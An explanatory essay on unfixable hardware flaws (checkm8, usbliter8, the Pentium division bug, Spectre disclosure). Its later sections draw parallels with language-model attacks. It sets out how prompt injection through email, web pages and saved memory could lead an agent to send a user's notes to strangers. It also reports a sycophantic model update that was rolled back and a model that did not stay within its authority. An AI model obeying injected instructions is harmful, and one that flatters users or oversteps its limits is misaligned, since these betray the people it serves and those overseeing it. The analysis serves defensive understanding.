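The Secure Enclave, a separate processor on the same chip, guards the keys to the user's data and has its own boot ROM. Apple says this ROM checks the signature on the Enclave's software and, if it is wrong, is designed to block any use of the Enclave until the chip resets. An attacker who takes over the main processor's start-up therefore still has to deal with an Enclave running Apple's software.

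The key that unlocks the data depends on the owner's passcode and on a secret number built into the chip. Only the Enclave can combine the two, so an attacker has to try each passcode on the phone itself. The Enclave imposes longer and longer waits after wrong guesses. If it allowed one guess an hour, trying all million six-digit codes would take 114 years.

Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019) points out that Apple designed the Enclave assuming somebody would find another boot ROM exploit. It also describes a safeguard in the design that Apple presented in 2016. Engineers can "demote" a phone, which lowers its security settings for debugging, but the Enclave then changes its secret number, so the existing data can't be decrypted. Demotion is one of the two functions in usbliter8's published code. If the safeguard works the same way on the A12 and A13, a thief who used that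 function would make the data unreadable.

Without the passcode, an investigator who uses checkm8 on a locked phone gets little beyond the data that the phone needs at all times and so cannot encrypt. SANS, a security training organisation, says that a full copy of the files requires the passcode and that the tool it describes cannot guess the passcode.

The newer phones should expose even less user data. Apple describes a register, a small store on the chip, that the Enclave checks before allowing access to that data. From the A12 onwards, the boot ROM records in this register that the phone is entering DFU mode. usbliter8 can start only once the phone is in that mode, so the Enclave can already restrict access by then. The chips affected by checkm8 did not record DFU mode in this way. An attacker might still manage to change the register, but that would be an extra step.

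### How the limits wear away

The T2, a security chip that Apple built into many Macs, is closely related to the A10 and has the same flaw in its boot ROM. In 2020, developers adapted checkm8 to it. Attackers still needed to connect a cable, but they could now use a flaw associated with old phones against fairly new laptops.

Using an exploit also takes skill, but that limit disappears once somebody builds the exploit into a product. Elcomsoft's *iOS Forensic Toolkit 8.0 Now Official* announced a tool, sold to investigators, that applies checkm8 to 76 devices. Paradigm Shift published its usbliter8 code on 18 June 2026, and the original version could only demote a phone or start an altered loader. By 15 July, Elcomsoft had released a modified version for the A12, described in *A12 usbliter8 BootROM sigpatches* (2026), that could also read and write the phone's memory and work with existing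 software. Elcomsoft considers this version as capable as the older exploits. Paradigm Shift then took down its own write-up after another forensics company sued it, as MacRumors' *Lawsuit Filed After Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Hit With New Unpatchable* (2026) reported, but others were already building on the code.

The fault in the boot ROM has stayed the same, but Apple can still limit checkm8 through the layers it controls, and Apple and Elcomsoft have each gained ground in turn. Apple strengthened the Enclave's protection on the last vulnerable phones, the iPhone 8, 8 Plus and X. With iOS 14 to 15.7, investigators had to remove the passcode from these phones before using the exploit, which they could normally do only if they knew it. Elcomsoft found a way round the equivalent protection on the iPhone 7. With iOS 16, Apple blocked access to the data on A11 phones if the owner had ever set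 a passcode, which broke Elcomsoft's method days before its planned release. Elcomsoft later announced in *Passcode removal requirement dropped for most checkm8 extractions* that investigators no longer had to remove the passcode for most extractions, though this does not mean they could do without the passcode.

An attacker can also combine flaws. In 2021, researchers used existing software flaws to make an iPhone repeat its cryptographic calculations hundreds of millions of times while they took physical measurements of the chip. They used these side-channel measurements to work out the secret number built into the chip. With that number, an attacker can copy the encrypted data and guess passcodes on other machines that don't enforce a wait between guesses. At 1,000 guesses a second, trying a million codes takes less than 17 minutes. The experiment shows why a long passcode is worth having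 on a phone with a known boot flaw, though it doesn't establish that the same measurements would work on an A12 or A13.

The operating system is the final layer of protection, and it weakens as a phone ages. The iPhone XS, XS Max and XR, which have the A12 chip, cannot run iOS 26 or 27. iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* (2026) reported in October that these phones had just received a fix for a flaw in handling graphics files, four weeks after Apple fixed it on newer models. Apple had heard that attackers might already be using the flaw against selected people. This flaw is unrelated to the boot ROM, and attackers don't need a cable to exploit it. But owners of these phones now get software fixes later, in addition to having a permanent hardware flaw.

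### Who is still at risk

Hatleback and colleagues gave checkm8 a base severity score of 5.6 out of 10, which is moderate for an exploit that lets an attacker run any code. The score is reasonable for someone who keeps their phone with them, but it is less useful to someone whose phone the police have seized, because the officers already have everything in the table except perhaps the board.

The Hacker News (2026) likewise rates the practical risk of usbliter8 as low for most people, but advises organisations with high security needs to replace affected devices and, until then, to control where and when anyone can plug them in. OKDiario's *Apple acaba de confirmar una brecha de seguridad en estos modelos* identifies owners of stolen or confiscated phones and people who face targeted attacks as being at risk. It also reports Apple's position that the flaw does not by itself give access to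 photos, messages or files.

The Hacker News added that nobody had publicly reported any use of the flaw in real attacks by 19 June, but this turned out to be weak evidence that it had not been used. On 7 July, Magnet Forensics, which makes the phone-unlocking tool GrayKey, filed its lawsuit over the publication. Magnet said it had already used the flaw to let customers into iPhones, according to The Star's *iPhone hacking firm sues ex-worker over alleged theft of secrets* (2026). The complaint quoted in 9to5Mac's *New lawsuit alleges unpatchable Apple chip exploit was developed using stolen trade* (2026) dates a contractor's work on the capability to between November 2023 and November 2024. These are one party's claims in a dispute, but Magnet had little reason to invent them. They suggest that police forces had access to the flaw well before owners could have known about it.

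Magnet also says its technique recovered evidence that would otherwise have been inaccessible. Since usbliter8 does not open encrypted data on its own, Magnet presumably combined it with other methods. RBC-Ukraine's *Проблема у самому чипі*, which relays a TechCrunch report, likewise says that an attacker would need to chain several more flaws to reach the data. It adds that large forensics companies probably already had private boot ROM exploits.

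When an affected phone has been out of its owner's hands, it is safer to restart it before entering the passcode, because restarting removes an altered system that depends on the exploit. Restarting can't protect data that somebody has already copied. The only complete remedy is to buy a newer phone, which Apple has left to the owners.

### What an attacker needs to exploit a model

The same questions apply to a language model, but the answers depend heavily on the kind of attack.

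| Attack | What the attacker must control | How long the effect lasts | What can still limit the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak of a hosted model | An account and the wording of the requests | Usually one conversation | The provider's filters; closing the account |
| Prompt injection in an agent that reads the web | Some text on a page that the agent reads | Usually one task, unless the agent saves the text | Limits on the agent's tools and data |
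| Misuse of a downloaded model | A copy of the weights and a computer that can run them | As long as anyone keeps the altered copy | Very little that the developer controls |
| Attack on someone else's application built on a downloaded model | A way to get text into the application | Usually one conversation or task | The application's own filters and limits |

The last two rows involve the same weights but very different victims. A person who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model gains more than an iPhone owner who uses checkm8, because they can save the changed model, it still works after a restart, and others can copy it.

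An attacker targeting a company's customer-service assistant does not control the company's computer, but if the assistant runs on an open-weight model, the attacker can download the same model and practise in private until an attack works. Phone hackers similarly buy a second-hand iPhone of the type they want to break into and practise on that. Practising on a copy keeps the company from noticing hundreds of failed attempts, but the attacker still has to get the finished text into the real assistant, where filters may stop it.

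### What takes the place of physical access

Physical access protects iPhone owners because an attacker has to obtain it again for every phone, whereas the exploit only has to be built once. After Paradigm Shift defeated the A13's extra defence, anyone with its code could benefit from that work. Elcomsoft's customers don't need to understand use-after-free errors. A requirement that every attack must meet again therefore protects for much longer than a technical difficulty that one person can solve and publish.

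Jailbreaks depend mostly on that kind of difficulty. Finding a method that gets past a hosted model's safeguards may take months, but once it is public, other people can paste it into their own conversations. The provider can then block the method or close accounts, whereas a phone maker can't block someone who has the phone and a cable. Requiring an account is a weak barrier if anyone can open another in a few minutes, but a stronger one if the provider checks who the user is, as Anthropic does before giving people access to Claude Mythos 5. An attacker would then have to pass the check or steal an approved user's account.

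A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up this kind of control, because everyone who downloads them has the equivalent of physical possession of a device.

For prompt injection, the closest equivalent to holding the phone is being able to put text in front of the model. How hard that is depends mostly on what the model is given to read, rather than on the model itself. If a company's agent reads only manuals written by the company's own staff, an outsider has to break into the company's files or persuade an employee to add a document. The same agent is far more exposed if it reads product reviews, because anyone can write one.

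### How connected tools remove the requirements

Suppose Alice starts with an agent that reads only her own notes and answers questions about them, then adds one feature at a time:

1. She connects her inbox. Until now, an outsider had to get into her computer to reach the agent. Anyone who knows her email address can now send it text.
2. She lets it search the web. The attacker no longer needs to know that Alice exists. One page with a hidden instruction can affect every agent that reads it, whereas someone with a cable has to deal with phones one by one.
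3. She lets it send email. An injected instruction could previously only spoil an answer. It can now send her notes to a stranger.
4. She lets it save reminders for later sessions. If the agent saves the injected instruction as a reminder, it may follow it again the next day. Starting a new conversation no longer clears the attack in the way that restarting an iPhone clears checkm8.

None of these changes alters the weights, and each makes the agent more useful. The inbox and the web search increase the number of people who can attack it, while the ability to send email increases the damage they can do. The order of the changes doesn't matter much, because attackers can do little with an agent that can send email but reads nothing from outsiders, or with one that reads the whole web but can only display an answer, although that answer may still mislead Alice.

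Alice can put some of the requirements back. If the agent opens email only from people in her address book, an attacker first has to take over one of their accounts or fool the sender check. If the agent has to ask her before it writes to a new address, the attacker needs her approval for each theft, much as an attacker needs the cable for each attack on a phone. This works only if she reads what she approves.

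Attackers need a cable to use checkm8 on an iPhone because of the hardware, and they still needed one when developers extended the exploit to the T2. An agent's owner can remove the equivalent requirement in a settings menu. If a company accepted the risk of prompt injection when its agent read only internal manuals, it has to reassess that risk when somebody connects the agent to email, even if the model hasn't changed.

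## Recalling the product or living with the flaw

Apple left owners of affected iPhones to buy newer ones. Intel was at first almost as reluctant to replace its new Pentium processor in 1994, when the chip turned out to divide some numbers wrongly. But within two months of hearing from a mathematician who had found the fault, Intel was offering every owner a free replacement.

Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor in Virginia, was adding up the reciprocals of prime numbers on several computers. Nicely's *Pentium FDIV flaw* (2011) describes how he first saw a discrepancy in June 1994 and spent months looking for a mistake in his own program. By late October he had reproduced the error on three Pentiums, one of them on display in an office-supply shop. He called Intel, got no useful answer in six days, and emailed people who might have other Pentiums to test. Intel had known since about June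 and was already preparing a corrected chip, but had not told its customers.

### Five wrong entries in a table

When dividing, the Pentium's predecessor, the 486, worked out one binary digit of the answer at each step, much as people do long division on paper, while the Pentium works out two. It uses the leading digits of the divisor and of the remainder, the amount still left to divide, to look up the next part of the answer in a table. The table can supply −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. This value doesn't have to be exactly right, because a later negative value can correct one that is too high, just as 29 can be written as three tens minus one.

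The correction has limits. Let r be the remainder divided by the divisor, and let q be the value from the table. The next step then starts from

r′ = 4 × (r − q)

The method works as long as r stays between −8/3 and 8/3. Suppose r is 2.6. If the table supplies 2, the next value is 2.4 and the division continues normally. If the table supplies 0, the next value is 10.4, and no digit in the table is large enough to bring it back into range.

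Five of the table's 2,048 entries held 0 where they should have held 2. Ken Shirriff, in *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), examined the circuit under a microscope and found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless. Intel had said that a script dropped some entries when transferring the table to the chip's design. Shirriff thinks the engineers made a mathematical mistake about where the table's upper edge should be, because the missing entries follow the edge that mistake would have produced.

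Intel corrected the flaw simply by filling all the unused entries with 2, which also made the circuit about a third smaller. But the Pentium could not accept microcode updates, so owners could get the correction only in a new chip.

Because of the way the Pentium adds, it reaches the five bad entries only after an unusual run of carried digits. About one in 9 billion random pairs of numbers causes an error, and the error is usually in the ninth or tenth decimal digit. The best-known example, which the engineer Tim Coe found, is much worse:

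| | 4195835 / 3145727 | The result multiplied by 3145727 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.333820449 | 4195835 |
| Flawed Pentium | 1.333739069 | 4195579 |

Anyone with a spreadsheet could try it.

### Once in 27,000 years or once in 24 days

After the story reached the press in November, Intel published an estimate of how often a spreadsheet user would get a wrong result. IBM, which sold computers with Pentium chips, published a very different estimate on 12 December and stopped shipping those computers.

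| | Intel | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error in one division | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| Divisions per day | 1,000 | 4.2 million |
| Average time between errors | About 27,000 years | About 24 days |

Intel had assumed that every pattern of binary digits was equally likely. IBM Research (1994) objected that people mostly calculate with short decimal numbers such as prices, and that these produce dangerous divisors much more often. Many of the dangerous divisors are just below a whole number such as 3 or 9. Dividing by exactly 3 is safe, but a computer that subtracts 1.1 from 4.1 can get a number slightly below 3, because it cannot store either decimal exactly. In IBM's experiments, simple arithmetic gave a dangerous divisor between once in 250 results and once in 3,000. IBM settled on one in 1,000 and estimated that one numerator in 100,000 would then cause an error, for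 a combined rate of one error in 100 million divisions.

That accounts for only a small part of the disagreement. IBM's estimate of the chance of an error is 90 times Intel's, but its estimate of the number of divisions is 4,200 times Intel's. IBM assumed that a user's spreadsheet calculates continuously for 15 minutes a day, at about 5,000 divisions per second.

In *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, a trade-journal analysis from December 1994, Gwennap found this assumption ludicrous. Most spreadsheets recalculate in a fraction of a second and mostly repeat earlier divisions. A repeated division gives the same answer, so it adds no new chance of an error. Gwennap also noted that IBM made a rival processor and stood to gain from Intel's embarrassment. Nicely, who had no such interest, thought Intel's analysis was closer to the truth.

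Still, an average for typical users doesn't show how often unusual users would get errors. Stanford University's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application* reports that Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt found error rates from one in 40 billion to one in a few thousand, depending on the application. Gwennap estimated that an engineer whose programs did 100 million divisions a day would get a wrong result about every three months, with no sign of the error.

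### From proof of need to replacement on request

At first, Intel replaced chips only for people who could show they needed accurate division. Callers who said they did heavy calculation got a new chip in return for a $400 deposit, which ensured that they returned the old one. Intel tried to talk everyone else out of a replacement, although Gwennap reported that it would give in to anyone who insisted. He expected this programme to cost less than $10 million. Replacing all 4 to 5 million flawed chips, at about $250 each for manufacture, shipping and labour, would have cost more than $1 billion.

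Software could also avoid the fault by checking each divisor and, if it was dangerous, multiplying both numbers by 7/8 before dividing. This leaves the answer unchanged but gives the divisor a different pattern of digits. The check slowed programs by less than 5 per cent, but it protected only people who got new versions of their programs.

So Intel had a good technical case for its limited offer, and Shirriff still thinks replacing the chips was a huge expense for little benefit. But customers resented having to justify themselves to the company that had sold them a faulty product. On 20 December, Intel (1994) offered a free replacement to any owner who asked, at any time during the computer's life. It apologised for a policy that had seemed "arrogant and uncaring" to some people, but maintained that the flaw was extremely minor.

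Ken Shoemaker, an engineer on the Pentium, suggested that the outcry was so strong because the fault was easy to reproduce. Coe's division fails every time on a flawed chip, so owners could see the fault on their own screens in a minute, even if Intel told them they would never encounter it in their work.

The Moscow Times' *Intel Offers to Replace Chip* reported that an Intel official initially put the cost of replacements at $30 million or more. Intel's 1994 annual report records a charge of $475 million. That charge also covered unsold chips that Intel had to write off, though people often quote it as the price of the recall. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel Takes $475-Million Earnings Hit* (1995), Intel had deliberately estimated high to avoid a second charge, and it would not reveal how many owners had returned their computers.

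### Phenom and Cougar Point

AMD faced a similar decision in late 2007 over its first four-core processors, the Phenom for desktop computers and a version of the Opteron for servers. Each core in these chips had its own cache, and all four shared another. When a core updated an entry in the page table, which maps memory, an unfinished copy could end up in the shared cache. A second core could then read that copy and change it, leaving the two cores with different versions of the same entry. AnandTech's *The "TLB Bug" Explained* says the machine could then freeze or, worse, silently corrupt data.

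AMD's workaround, a firmware update, stopped the processor from using the faulty mechanism, which slowed some programs far more than others. Shimpi (2008), in *AMD's B3 Stepping Phenom Previewed, TLB Hardware Fix Tested*, compared a Phenom with and without the workaround and found that it slowed video encoding by 3.1 per cent and the file-compression program WinRAR by 72.8 per cent.

The Tech Report wrote that AMD stopped general shipments of the Opterons but continued to sell Phenoms. Both chips had the same fault, but a rare freeze on a home computer is a nuisance, while corrupted data on a company's server can be very expensive. AMD corrected the fault in its next revision of the chip and planned no other fix for those already sold. It also let Phenom owners turn off the workaround with its tuning software if they preferred speed.

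In January 2011, Intel found a fault in Cougar Point, a support chip that connects a processor to disk drives. One transistor received too much voltage and could wear out, which would disable some of the chip's drive connections. Shimpi (2011), in *The Source of Intel's Cougar Point SATA Bug*, reported at least a 5 per cent chance of this happening within three years. The transistor was left over from an earlier design and did nothing useful, so Intel could fix new chips by cutting off its power.

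Computers with the chip had been shipping for only three weeks when Intel halted deliveries. The company set aside $700 million to repair and replace what it had already sold, and expected to lose about $300 million in revenue that quarter. Intel told Shimpi that this was not a full recall. Only four of the chip's six drive connections were at risk, so a laptop that used only the other two would never have the problem and might not need a repair.

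The table compares these decisions with the responses to the flaws covered earlier. Some of the reasons in the last column are inferences, because the companies did not always give their own.

| Flaw | Remedy for existing owners | Cost | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium division, 1994 | Free replacement on request | $475 million charge for Intel | Customers no longer accepted Intel's judgment of their needs |
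| Phenom cache, 2007 | Firmware workaround | 3 to 73 per cent of speed in five tests | Faults were rare on home computers |
| Cougar Point, 2011 | Repair or replacement of affected systems | $700 million for Intel, plus lost sales | Ordinary use would wear the part out |
| Spectre and Meltdown, 2018 | Microcode and software; no general replacement | Lost speed for owners | No comparable chip was free of Spectre |
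| checkm8, 2019 | None for the boot ROM | A new phone, for owners who want a full remedy | An attacker needs the phone and a cable |
| Intel voltage fault, 2024 | New microcode, replacement of damaged chips and two more years of warranty | Replacements for Intel; crashes and delays for owners | The update protected chips that were still healthy |

### What separates a recall from tolerance

Intel could offer new Pentiums because it had a corrected design and could manufacture it in quantity. It could not do the same for Spectre in January 2018, because a new processor would have had the same flaw. But having a corrected product is not enough by itself. Apple was already selling phones without the fault behind checkm8, but it would have had to give owners a new phone to replace one small piece of code.

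A recall is also more likely if people meet the fault in ordinary use. Cougar Point is the clearest case, because a disk drive could disappear from a computer that was being used normally. Spectre and checkm8 cause harm only when somebody exploits them, which makes them harder to assess but no less serious. Intel could estimate that a random division would go wrong about once in 9 billion times, but a rate like that doesn't measure the risk from an attacker, who deliberately looks for the input that fails.

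Workarounds reduce the pressure for a recall, but their value depends on how the owner uses the product. Someone who used a Phenom to encode videos would hardly have noticed AMD's update, while someone who compressed files all day would have had good reason to want a new processor.

The company that decides on a recall also usually pays for it, while its customers bear the burden of a workaround. The workarounds for Spectre and the Phenom flaw slowed customers' computers, and that loss did not appear in the chipmakers' accounts. That is a reason to check a manufacturer's claim that a workaround is good enough, just as Gwennap was right to check IBM's claim that the Pentium was not good enough.

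By these standards, Intel should have been able to leave the division fault in place. Few people would have run into it, the software workaround was cheap and a full replacement was expensive. But the standards measure only technical harm, and Intel had also hidden the fault for months, then asked customers to trust its opinion of how much the fault mattered.

### Withdrawing a hosted model

The provider of a hosted model often has a clean replacement ready in the previous version. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they described harmful plans or false beliefs.

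*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the withdrawal. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday, it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The new prompt mitigated the fault that the update had introduced, and restoring the earlier version removed it. Users did not have to return or install anything.

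All the considerations from hardware favoured this decision. OpenAI still had the version it had been running until a few days before, users were encountering the fault in ordinary conversations, and changing the prompt only partly fixed it. Returning to the earlier version was also cheap compared with replacing millions of chips.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had given good results. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and went ahead. Intel's estimate for the Pentium had a related weakness, because it was accurate for random numbers but did not cover the calculations people actually do.

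Going back to an earlier version of a model does not help with prompt injection, because the earlier version is vulnerable too. Intel had the same problem with Spectre. A provider can still withdraw the model from some uses, much as AMD held back Opterons but sold Phenoms. For example, it could stop offering the model for agents that read email and send payments, but keep it available for summarising public reports. A company that uses the model can make the same choice, as the delivery firm DPD did when it switched off its chatbot.

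Switching to a newer model usually disrupts users more than switching to a corrected chip. AMD's revised Phenom compressed files at 1,357 kilobytes per second, almost exactly as fast as the old one without the workaround, so nobody had a reason to prefer the old chip. A new language model may answer almost every question differently, including those its predecessor answered well. A company that has spent months adjusting its prompts to one model has to test them all again.

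OpenAI met this problem in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the older model, while others missed its warmer tone or had come to regard it as a companion. Within days, OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying subscribers. OpenAI was replacing an old product rather than recalling a faulty one, but a recall of a popular model would probably meet the same resistance, especially if users like the behaviour that the developer considers a fault. This could happen with flattery, which can be hard to tell apart from warmth.

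A Pentium owner could decline Intel's offer and still ask for a new chip years later, but ChatGPT's users could not keep the old model until OpenAI changed its mind. Intel had decided too quickly that its customers did not need a new product, and OpenAI decided too quickly that its users did. Keeping the old version available for a time would avoid some of this conflict, and is reasonable if the fault mainly affects the people who choose to keep using it. It would be a poor policy for a model that gives useful help to someone planning an attack, because that person would be among the most eager to keep it.

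None of this is possible with an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

### Withholding a model before release

A developer can avoid a recall by not releasing the model. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority.

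OpenAI gave up sales and perhaps some of its lead over competitors, but no customer lost a product they were using. Nobody had to retest prompts or get used to a different model. The decision was therefore easier than a withdrawal, where the same safety concern has to outweigh the disruption to existing users.

AMD delayed a faster, 2.4 GHz version of the Phenom and gave the cache erratum as the main reason, according to The Tech Report. But AMD kept selling the slower Phenoms, which had the same erratum.

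## Disclosing a flaw that has no fix

Intel kept quiet about the Pentium's division error for months, although nobody could have used the news to attack its customers. Announcing a security flaw early, however, can do harm because attackers learn about it too. People who find such a flaw therefore often agree to an embargo, during which they and the manufacturer keep it secret while preparing defences. If the flaw can't be fixed, it is harder to say what the secrecy is for and when it should end.

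### Why hardware embargoes are long

Manion (2018), in *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, explained the purpose of embargoes to the US Senate, arguing that telling the public about a flaw without also giving them a defence helps attackers. He managed vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, which later published the note on checkm8.

Google's Project Zero normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. That is often enough for software, where one company can write, test and distribute the repair. Apple says in *Report a security or privacy vulnerability* that it resolves most reports within 90 days.

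A processor flaw usually needs work from several companies, partly in sequence. The defence against Spectre variant 2, for example, needed new microcode, operating system changes and firmware updates, and everyone had to test the combination. Manion divides the organisations that may need to know in advance into three groups:

- the companies that made the flawed part, which for Spectre were the chipmakers
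- companies that build on that part, such as operating system developers
- in rare cases, large cloud companies and the people who protect critical infrastructure, such as power grids

Each additional organisation that knows the secret makes a leak more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that every organisation has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in any month. With 10 organisations, the chance that it stays secret for six months is 0.99^60, or about 55 per cent. With 50 organisations, the chance is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. Shortening the embargo to two months would raise the chance for 50 organisations to 37 per cent, but might not leave enough time to finish the work.

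Manion concludes that cases with more parties need shorter embargoes, even though they tend to involve the most work. He considers disclosure between one researcher and one company largely solved, but not disclosure among many companies.

### The Spectre and Meltdown embargo

Google's Project Zero told Intel about the flaws in June 2017. Intel (2018) told Congress that Google extended its usual 90-day disclosure deadline to 9 January 2018 after consulting the companies developing mitigations. A small group worked on the mitigations first. Intel then told some computer makers and cloud companies what they needed to know to install them, on condition that they kept the information confidential until the same date.

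Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the Linux kernel, said in a talk reported by eWeek that some kernel developers did not hear of the flaws until 25 October. Intel dealt separately with SUSE, Red Hat and Canonical, three companies that distribute Linux, and did not let them share information until the last week of December, by which time each had developed its own solution. Intel did not include Debian, a widely used version of Linux run by volunteers. In his slides, *Spectre, Meltdown, Forshadow, and Linux* (2018), Kroah-Hartman blamed the late notice for delaying the fixes and pointed out that most of the world doesn't run a company's version of Linux.

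The embargo failed partly because Linux's developers work in public, so outsiders could see them adding page-table isolation. Manion dates the first public information to November. Observers wondered why the developers were rushing in a large change that would slow computers down. In late December, an AMD engineer posted a patch that exempted AMD's processors. He explained that AMD's processors did not let speculative reads from an ordinary program reach more privileged data, which suggested what was wrong with other processors. SecurityWeek also mentions Microsoft's preparations as a clue. The Register reported a serious flaw in Intel's chips on 2 January, and Google and the other researchers published on 3 January, six days early.

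Some organisations with a strong interest in the flaws learned of them only then. These included CERT/CC and US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team. Intel had planned to brief governments shortly before 9 January. The Wall Street Journal found that Intel had already told the Chinese companies Alibaba and Lenovo, according to CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles*. Senator John Thune said Huawei had also known. Thune's committee asked 12 technology companies about the embargo, and only IBM reported contacting the US government before publication, according to MeriTalk.

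### What Congress asked

Nextgov's *House panel probes Meltdown, Spectre embargo* (2018) reported in January that four members of the House of Representatives had written to the companies. The members asked who had proposed the embargo, when the emergency teams found out, and whether anyone had studied its effect on sectors such as healthcare and energy.

Intel replied that industrial control systems were probably at low risk because most do not run unfamiliar software. It argued that telling their operators early would not have produced mitigations any faster and would have made a leak more likely. This was reasonable with respect to attacks, but the operators also needed time to test the updates, because a faulty update can stop a machine that no attacker could have reached. Thune and Greg Walden, who chaired the House committee, made this point in a letter described in the Senate Commerce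 Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018).

Some of the first updates were faulty. Besides Intel's unstable microcode, Manion lists Windows updates that stopped some AMD computers from starting. Worse, the first Meltdown update for Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 let any user read the kernel's memory and take full control of the machine. Manion attributes such failures to the complexity of the flaws and, in some cases, to short notice. A longer embargo wouldn't necessarily have prevented them, since Intel had more than six months.

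Manion still considered the process reasonably successful, but thought the companies had been too concerned about leaks. CERT/CC normally tells more organisations, and he knew of only a few leaks from them in 30 years and tens of thousands of cases. That is good evidence for telling more people, although few of those cases were probably as large or as interesting to outsiders as Spectre. Notice would have had to come considerably earlier to help. A Microsoft programme warns some governments five days before the company discloses a flaw, which would have been a day too late here.

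Intel declined to testify at the Senate committee's hearing in July 2018. In a white paper that October, the House committee called coordinated disclosure essential for organisations, according to PortSwigger's *Coordinated disclosure hailed as powerful and effective tool*. The committee still favoured keeping flaws secret for a time, despite its complaints about this embargo.

### The Linux process

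Intel handled its next major flaw, L1TF (also called Foreshadow), more openly. In the discussion *Handling of embargoed security issues*, Gleixner (2018) wrote that Intel told kernel developers earlier and let everyone involved talk to each other. Lutomirski (2018), in the same discussion, blamed the trouble with Spectre mainly on restrictions that had kept the developers from following a sane process.

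Linux's developers have since written down how they want to work. The Linux kernel documentation's *Embargoed hardware issues* describes these steps:

1. The chipmaker or researcher writes to a small hardware security team, whose members are Linus Torvalds, Kroah-Hartman and Thomas Gleixner.
2. The team chooses developers who know the affected code and sets up an encrypted mailing list for that flaw alone.
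3. The reporter supplies a list of the other organisations that know, so that their engineers can work together.
4. The developers can bring in more experts. If an expert works for none of the organisations on the list, the reporter has five working days to object, and silence counts as consent.
5. The developers prepare the fixes in a private copy of the code. On the agreed date, they publish them to everyone at once.

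The security team is not a formal body, so it cannot sign a non-disclosure agreement. Its members and the developers follow a memorandum instead, and anyone who breaks it loses access to the current case and future ones. This penalty deters violations to some extent because these developers depend on working together.

The process stops a chipmaker from keeping Linux's experts apart, but it doesn't give everyone early warning. In October 2023, Cook proposed a change, *Documentation*, in response to people who had repeatedly mistaken the mailing list for an advance notice service, when it is only for coordinating fixes. A company that distributes Linux but has no engineer working on the flaw gets the fix at the same time as attackers.

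The rules also limit an embargo to the minimum time everyone needs to prepare. They specifically discourage extending it to fit a conference date, because someone has to keep the unpublished fixes compatible with the changing kernel.

### Four later disclosures

| Flaw | When the manufacturer learned of it | Publication | New defence at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downfall | 24 August 2022 | August 2023 | Microcode |
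| TONTOU | 5 February 2026 | 6 August 2026 | A Linux fix for AMD chips; none for Intel chips |
| usbliter8 | Before publication | 18 June 2026 | None for the boot ROM |
| checkm8 | By summer 2018 | 27 September 2019 | None for the boot ROM |

Downfall is a flaw in an Intel instruction called Gather, which collects scattered values from memory. During speculative execution, the instruction can pass on data that another program left in the processor's internal registers. Moghimi's *Downfall* (2023) reports that he needed only two weeks to build an attack that stole encryption keys. According to CyberScoop, Intel asked him to keep the flaw secret for a year. At the end of that year, Intel released a microcode update that blocks the leak but can slow some programs by up to 50 per cent.

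In a FreeBSD forum thread titled *Downfall*, a user asked whether Intel had really needed the whole year. Outsiders can't tell, because they don't know how long the company spent writing and testing the microcode. The delay was risky. If an attacker had found the flaw independently, customers would have had no reason to suspect it, and Moghimi considers Downfall attacks hard to detect because they look much like ordinary programs.

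TONTOU, the attack that uses interrupts to get past Spectre defences, was under embargo for about six months. Trujillo and Yan told AMD and Intel first, then contacted a Linux maintainer on 3 March. According to MIT News, they also worked with AMD to warn cloud companies. The Linux fix is dated 2 June, two months before the researchers presented the attack at the Black Hat security conference. The gap doesn't prove that anyone waited for the conference, since distributors also had to get the fix to users. Intel added no mitigation, so the wait gave owners of its chips no new defence.

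After the secrecy ended, owners of AMD machines still had trouble using the information. The Hacker News found that AMD's bulletin named neither the fix nor a Linux version that contained it, and that the flaw had no CVE number, the standard label for looking up a security problem. An administrator had to know the title of the change in Linux's code to check whether a machine had the fix.

Paradigm Shift coordinated the release of usbliter8 with Apple, according to 9to5Mac's *New unpatchable exploit targets Apple devices with A12 and A13 chips*. The Hacker News reported that Apple had not issued a security advisory as of 19 June, a day after publication. Apple's policy is to say nothing about a flaw until it has finished investigating and "any necessary updates" are generally available. It is unclear how this policy applies to a flaw that no update can remove.

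axi0mX, who discovered checkm8, released the exploit for free and without an embargo. According to iClarified's *Permanent Unpatchable Bootrom Exploit Released for iPhone 4S to iPhone X!!* (2019), axi0mX found the flaw by studying a patch that Apple released in the summer of 2018. The patch corrected the USB code that Apple could still update, but the same mistake remained in the boot ROMs of phones it had already sold.

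### Secrecy when no repair is coming

Keeping an unfixable flaw secret can still protect people. Few attackers could have developed usbliter8 themselves, but many can use published code, and Elcomsoft had adapted it for its own tools within a month. While the flaw is secret, the manufacturer can also strengthen other layers, as Apple did with the Secure Enclave, or remove the flaw from its next chip.

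These benefits have to be weighed against the possibility that others already know about the flaw. Magnet's lawsuit suggests that police forces were using the flaw behind usbliter8 long before its publication. When checkm8 appeared, the security researcher Jonathan Levin claimed that phone-unlocking companies had built their business on such exploits. If others already know about a flaw, secrecy protects their advantage and leaves phone owners uninformed.

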